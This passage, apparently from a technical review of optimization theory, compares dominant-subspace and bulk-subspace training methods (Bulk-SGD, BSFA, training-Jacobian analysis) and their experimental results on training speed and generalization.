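Zakarin and Singh also varied the sizes of the dominant and bulk steps separately. Larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that emphasized the dominant steps, though some settings that favoured the bulk were competitive. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST data, Song and colleagues found that Bulk-SGD generalized as well as SGD. The evidence does not yet establish a general trade-off between faster training and better predictions.

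### Scaling the two parts separately

A more practical approach is to shrink the dominant part of each update rather than remove it. *BSFA* (Bulk-Space-Filtration-Accelerator; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the dominant part by α and the bulk part by γ.

They first trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on sentiment data, using k = 2, and changed α and γ after 4,000 steps of SGD. Raising α caused more spikes in the loss but hardly changed the speed of training. Raising γ to 3 made training much faster. Raising both to 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

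For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the dominant part is stable if λ₁ is below 2/(αη), and the bulk part is stable if λₖ₊₁ is below 2/(γη). With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, the sharpest direction can have curvature up to 4/η, but the curvature in every bulk direction must stay below 0.5/η. The method therefore depends on a large enough gap between the dominant eigenvalues and the rest.

Zhou and colleagues used these two factors and momentum to train the image classifiers ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100. BSFA needed 50 epochs to match the test accuracy that the tuned baseline reached in 200.

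Computing Hessian eigenvectors is too slow for larger models. It took 10.28 seconds per update in a test by Zhou and colleagues, who instead use the directions in which recent updates varied most, since updates along sharp directions oscillate. This takes 0.12 seconds and gave nearly the same subspace in the small transformer. For larger models, they apply the method separately to each block of parameters, so it gives local estimates rather than the top eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

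This version needed about half as many steps as the optimizer AdamW on an image model and on two language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters. For the smaller language model, training time fell from 10.7 to 5.9 hours and validation loss was slightly lower, but memory use rose from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per GPU. Storing the extra data in 4-bit form cut memory use to 11.5 gigabytes, with a small loss of quality. Training diverged when the scheme excluded the normalization layers, which rescale activations.

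### A bulk in which training fails

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They also divide parameter space into a large bulk and a smaller remainder, but training confined to their bulk makes no progress unless they greatly enlarge it.

Belrose and Scherlis define the bulk using the whole training run instead of the Hessian at one point. They use the training Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial parameters. The bulk consists of the directions with singular values very close to 1, along which such a change carries through to the final parameters almost unaltered.

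On a quadratic loss, gradient flow, like gradient descent, leaves displacements in the null space unchanged, shrinks near-null ones very slowly, and amplifies those along directions of negative curvature. So by this definition, the bulk of the training Jacobian contains the null directions and the near-null directions that are too flat for displacements to shrink much during the run.

The main network has 64 hidden units and 4,810 parameters, and was trained for 25 epochs on small images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Roughly 500 were greater than 1, so training amplified changes in those directions, and about 750 were clearly below 1.

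Changing the trained weights along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for test images, but it did change predictions for random-noise images. Networks trained on random-noise images had almost no bulk. These results match the earlier account, in which null directions are parameter changes that leave outputs on the training data unchanged. They also suggest that structure in the inputs creates many of those directions.

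Belrose and Scherlis then restricted training to subspaces of different sizes. Training was effective with only about 300 of the directions with the smallest singular values, or about 1,000 of those with the largest. It took about 4,000 of the directions with singular values closest to 1, which is more than the bulk contains. Training on everything outside the bulk worked essentially as well as ordinary training.

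For this network, Song and colleagues' definition would put 10 directions in the dominant subspace and 4,800 in the bulk. The bulk would contain most of the directions that Belrose and Scherlis found useful and most of those they found useless. The comparison is approximate because Song and colleagues recompute their subspace during training, whereas Belrose and Scherlis fix theirs at the start.

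| Split | Directions on the flat side | Updates confined to the flat side |
|---|---|---|
| Range and null space, at a minimum | Zero curvature | Cannot lower the loss |
| Dominant subspace and bulk | All but the k sharpest | Train about as well as SGD at small learning rates |
| Training Jacobian | Changes to the starting point survive training | Make no progress |

### How far the results apply near a minimum

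Song and colleagues switched to the restricted updates when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer. Neither network was close to fitting its data, so the loss could still have had a substantial slope in directions that would be flat at a minimum. Progress in the bulk at that stage does not contradict the result that θ∥ stays fixed at an interpolating minimum under the linearized dynamics.

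Deng and colleagues find a similar restriction in their quadratic model. Their explanation of why bulk updates succeed applies only while the loss is well above its final level. Near convergence, noise can outweigh the remaining slope in the bulk too, and bulk updates can then raise the loss on average.

The Bulk-SGD experiments show that most of the training progress does not require the k sharpest directions, but not which other directions it does require, because they do not separate the null, near-null and moderately curved directions within the bulk. Belrose and Scherlis come closer to an answer by distinguishing directions that training changes from those it leaves alone, but they tested this only in a very small network.

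A more direct test would start from a network with almost zero squared error and split its updates into dominant, remaining curved and numerically null parts. The linearized theory predicts that the null part would be close to zero and that the curved parts would reduce the remaining loss. With label noise, the null part should instead produce the slow drift towards lower curvature.
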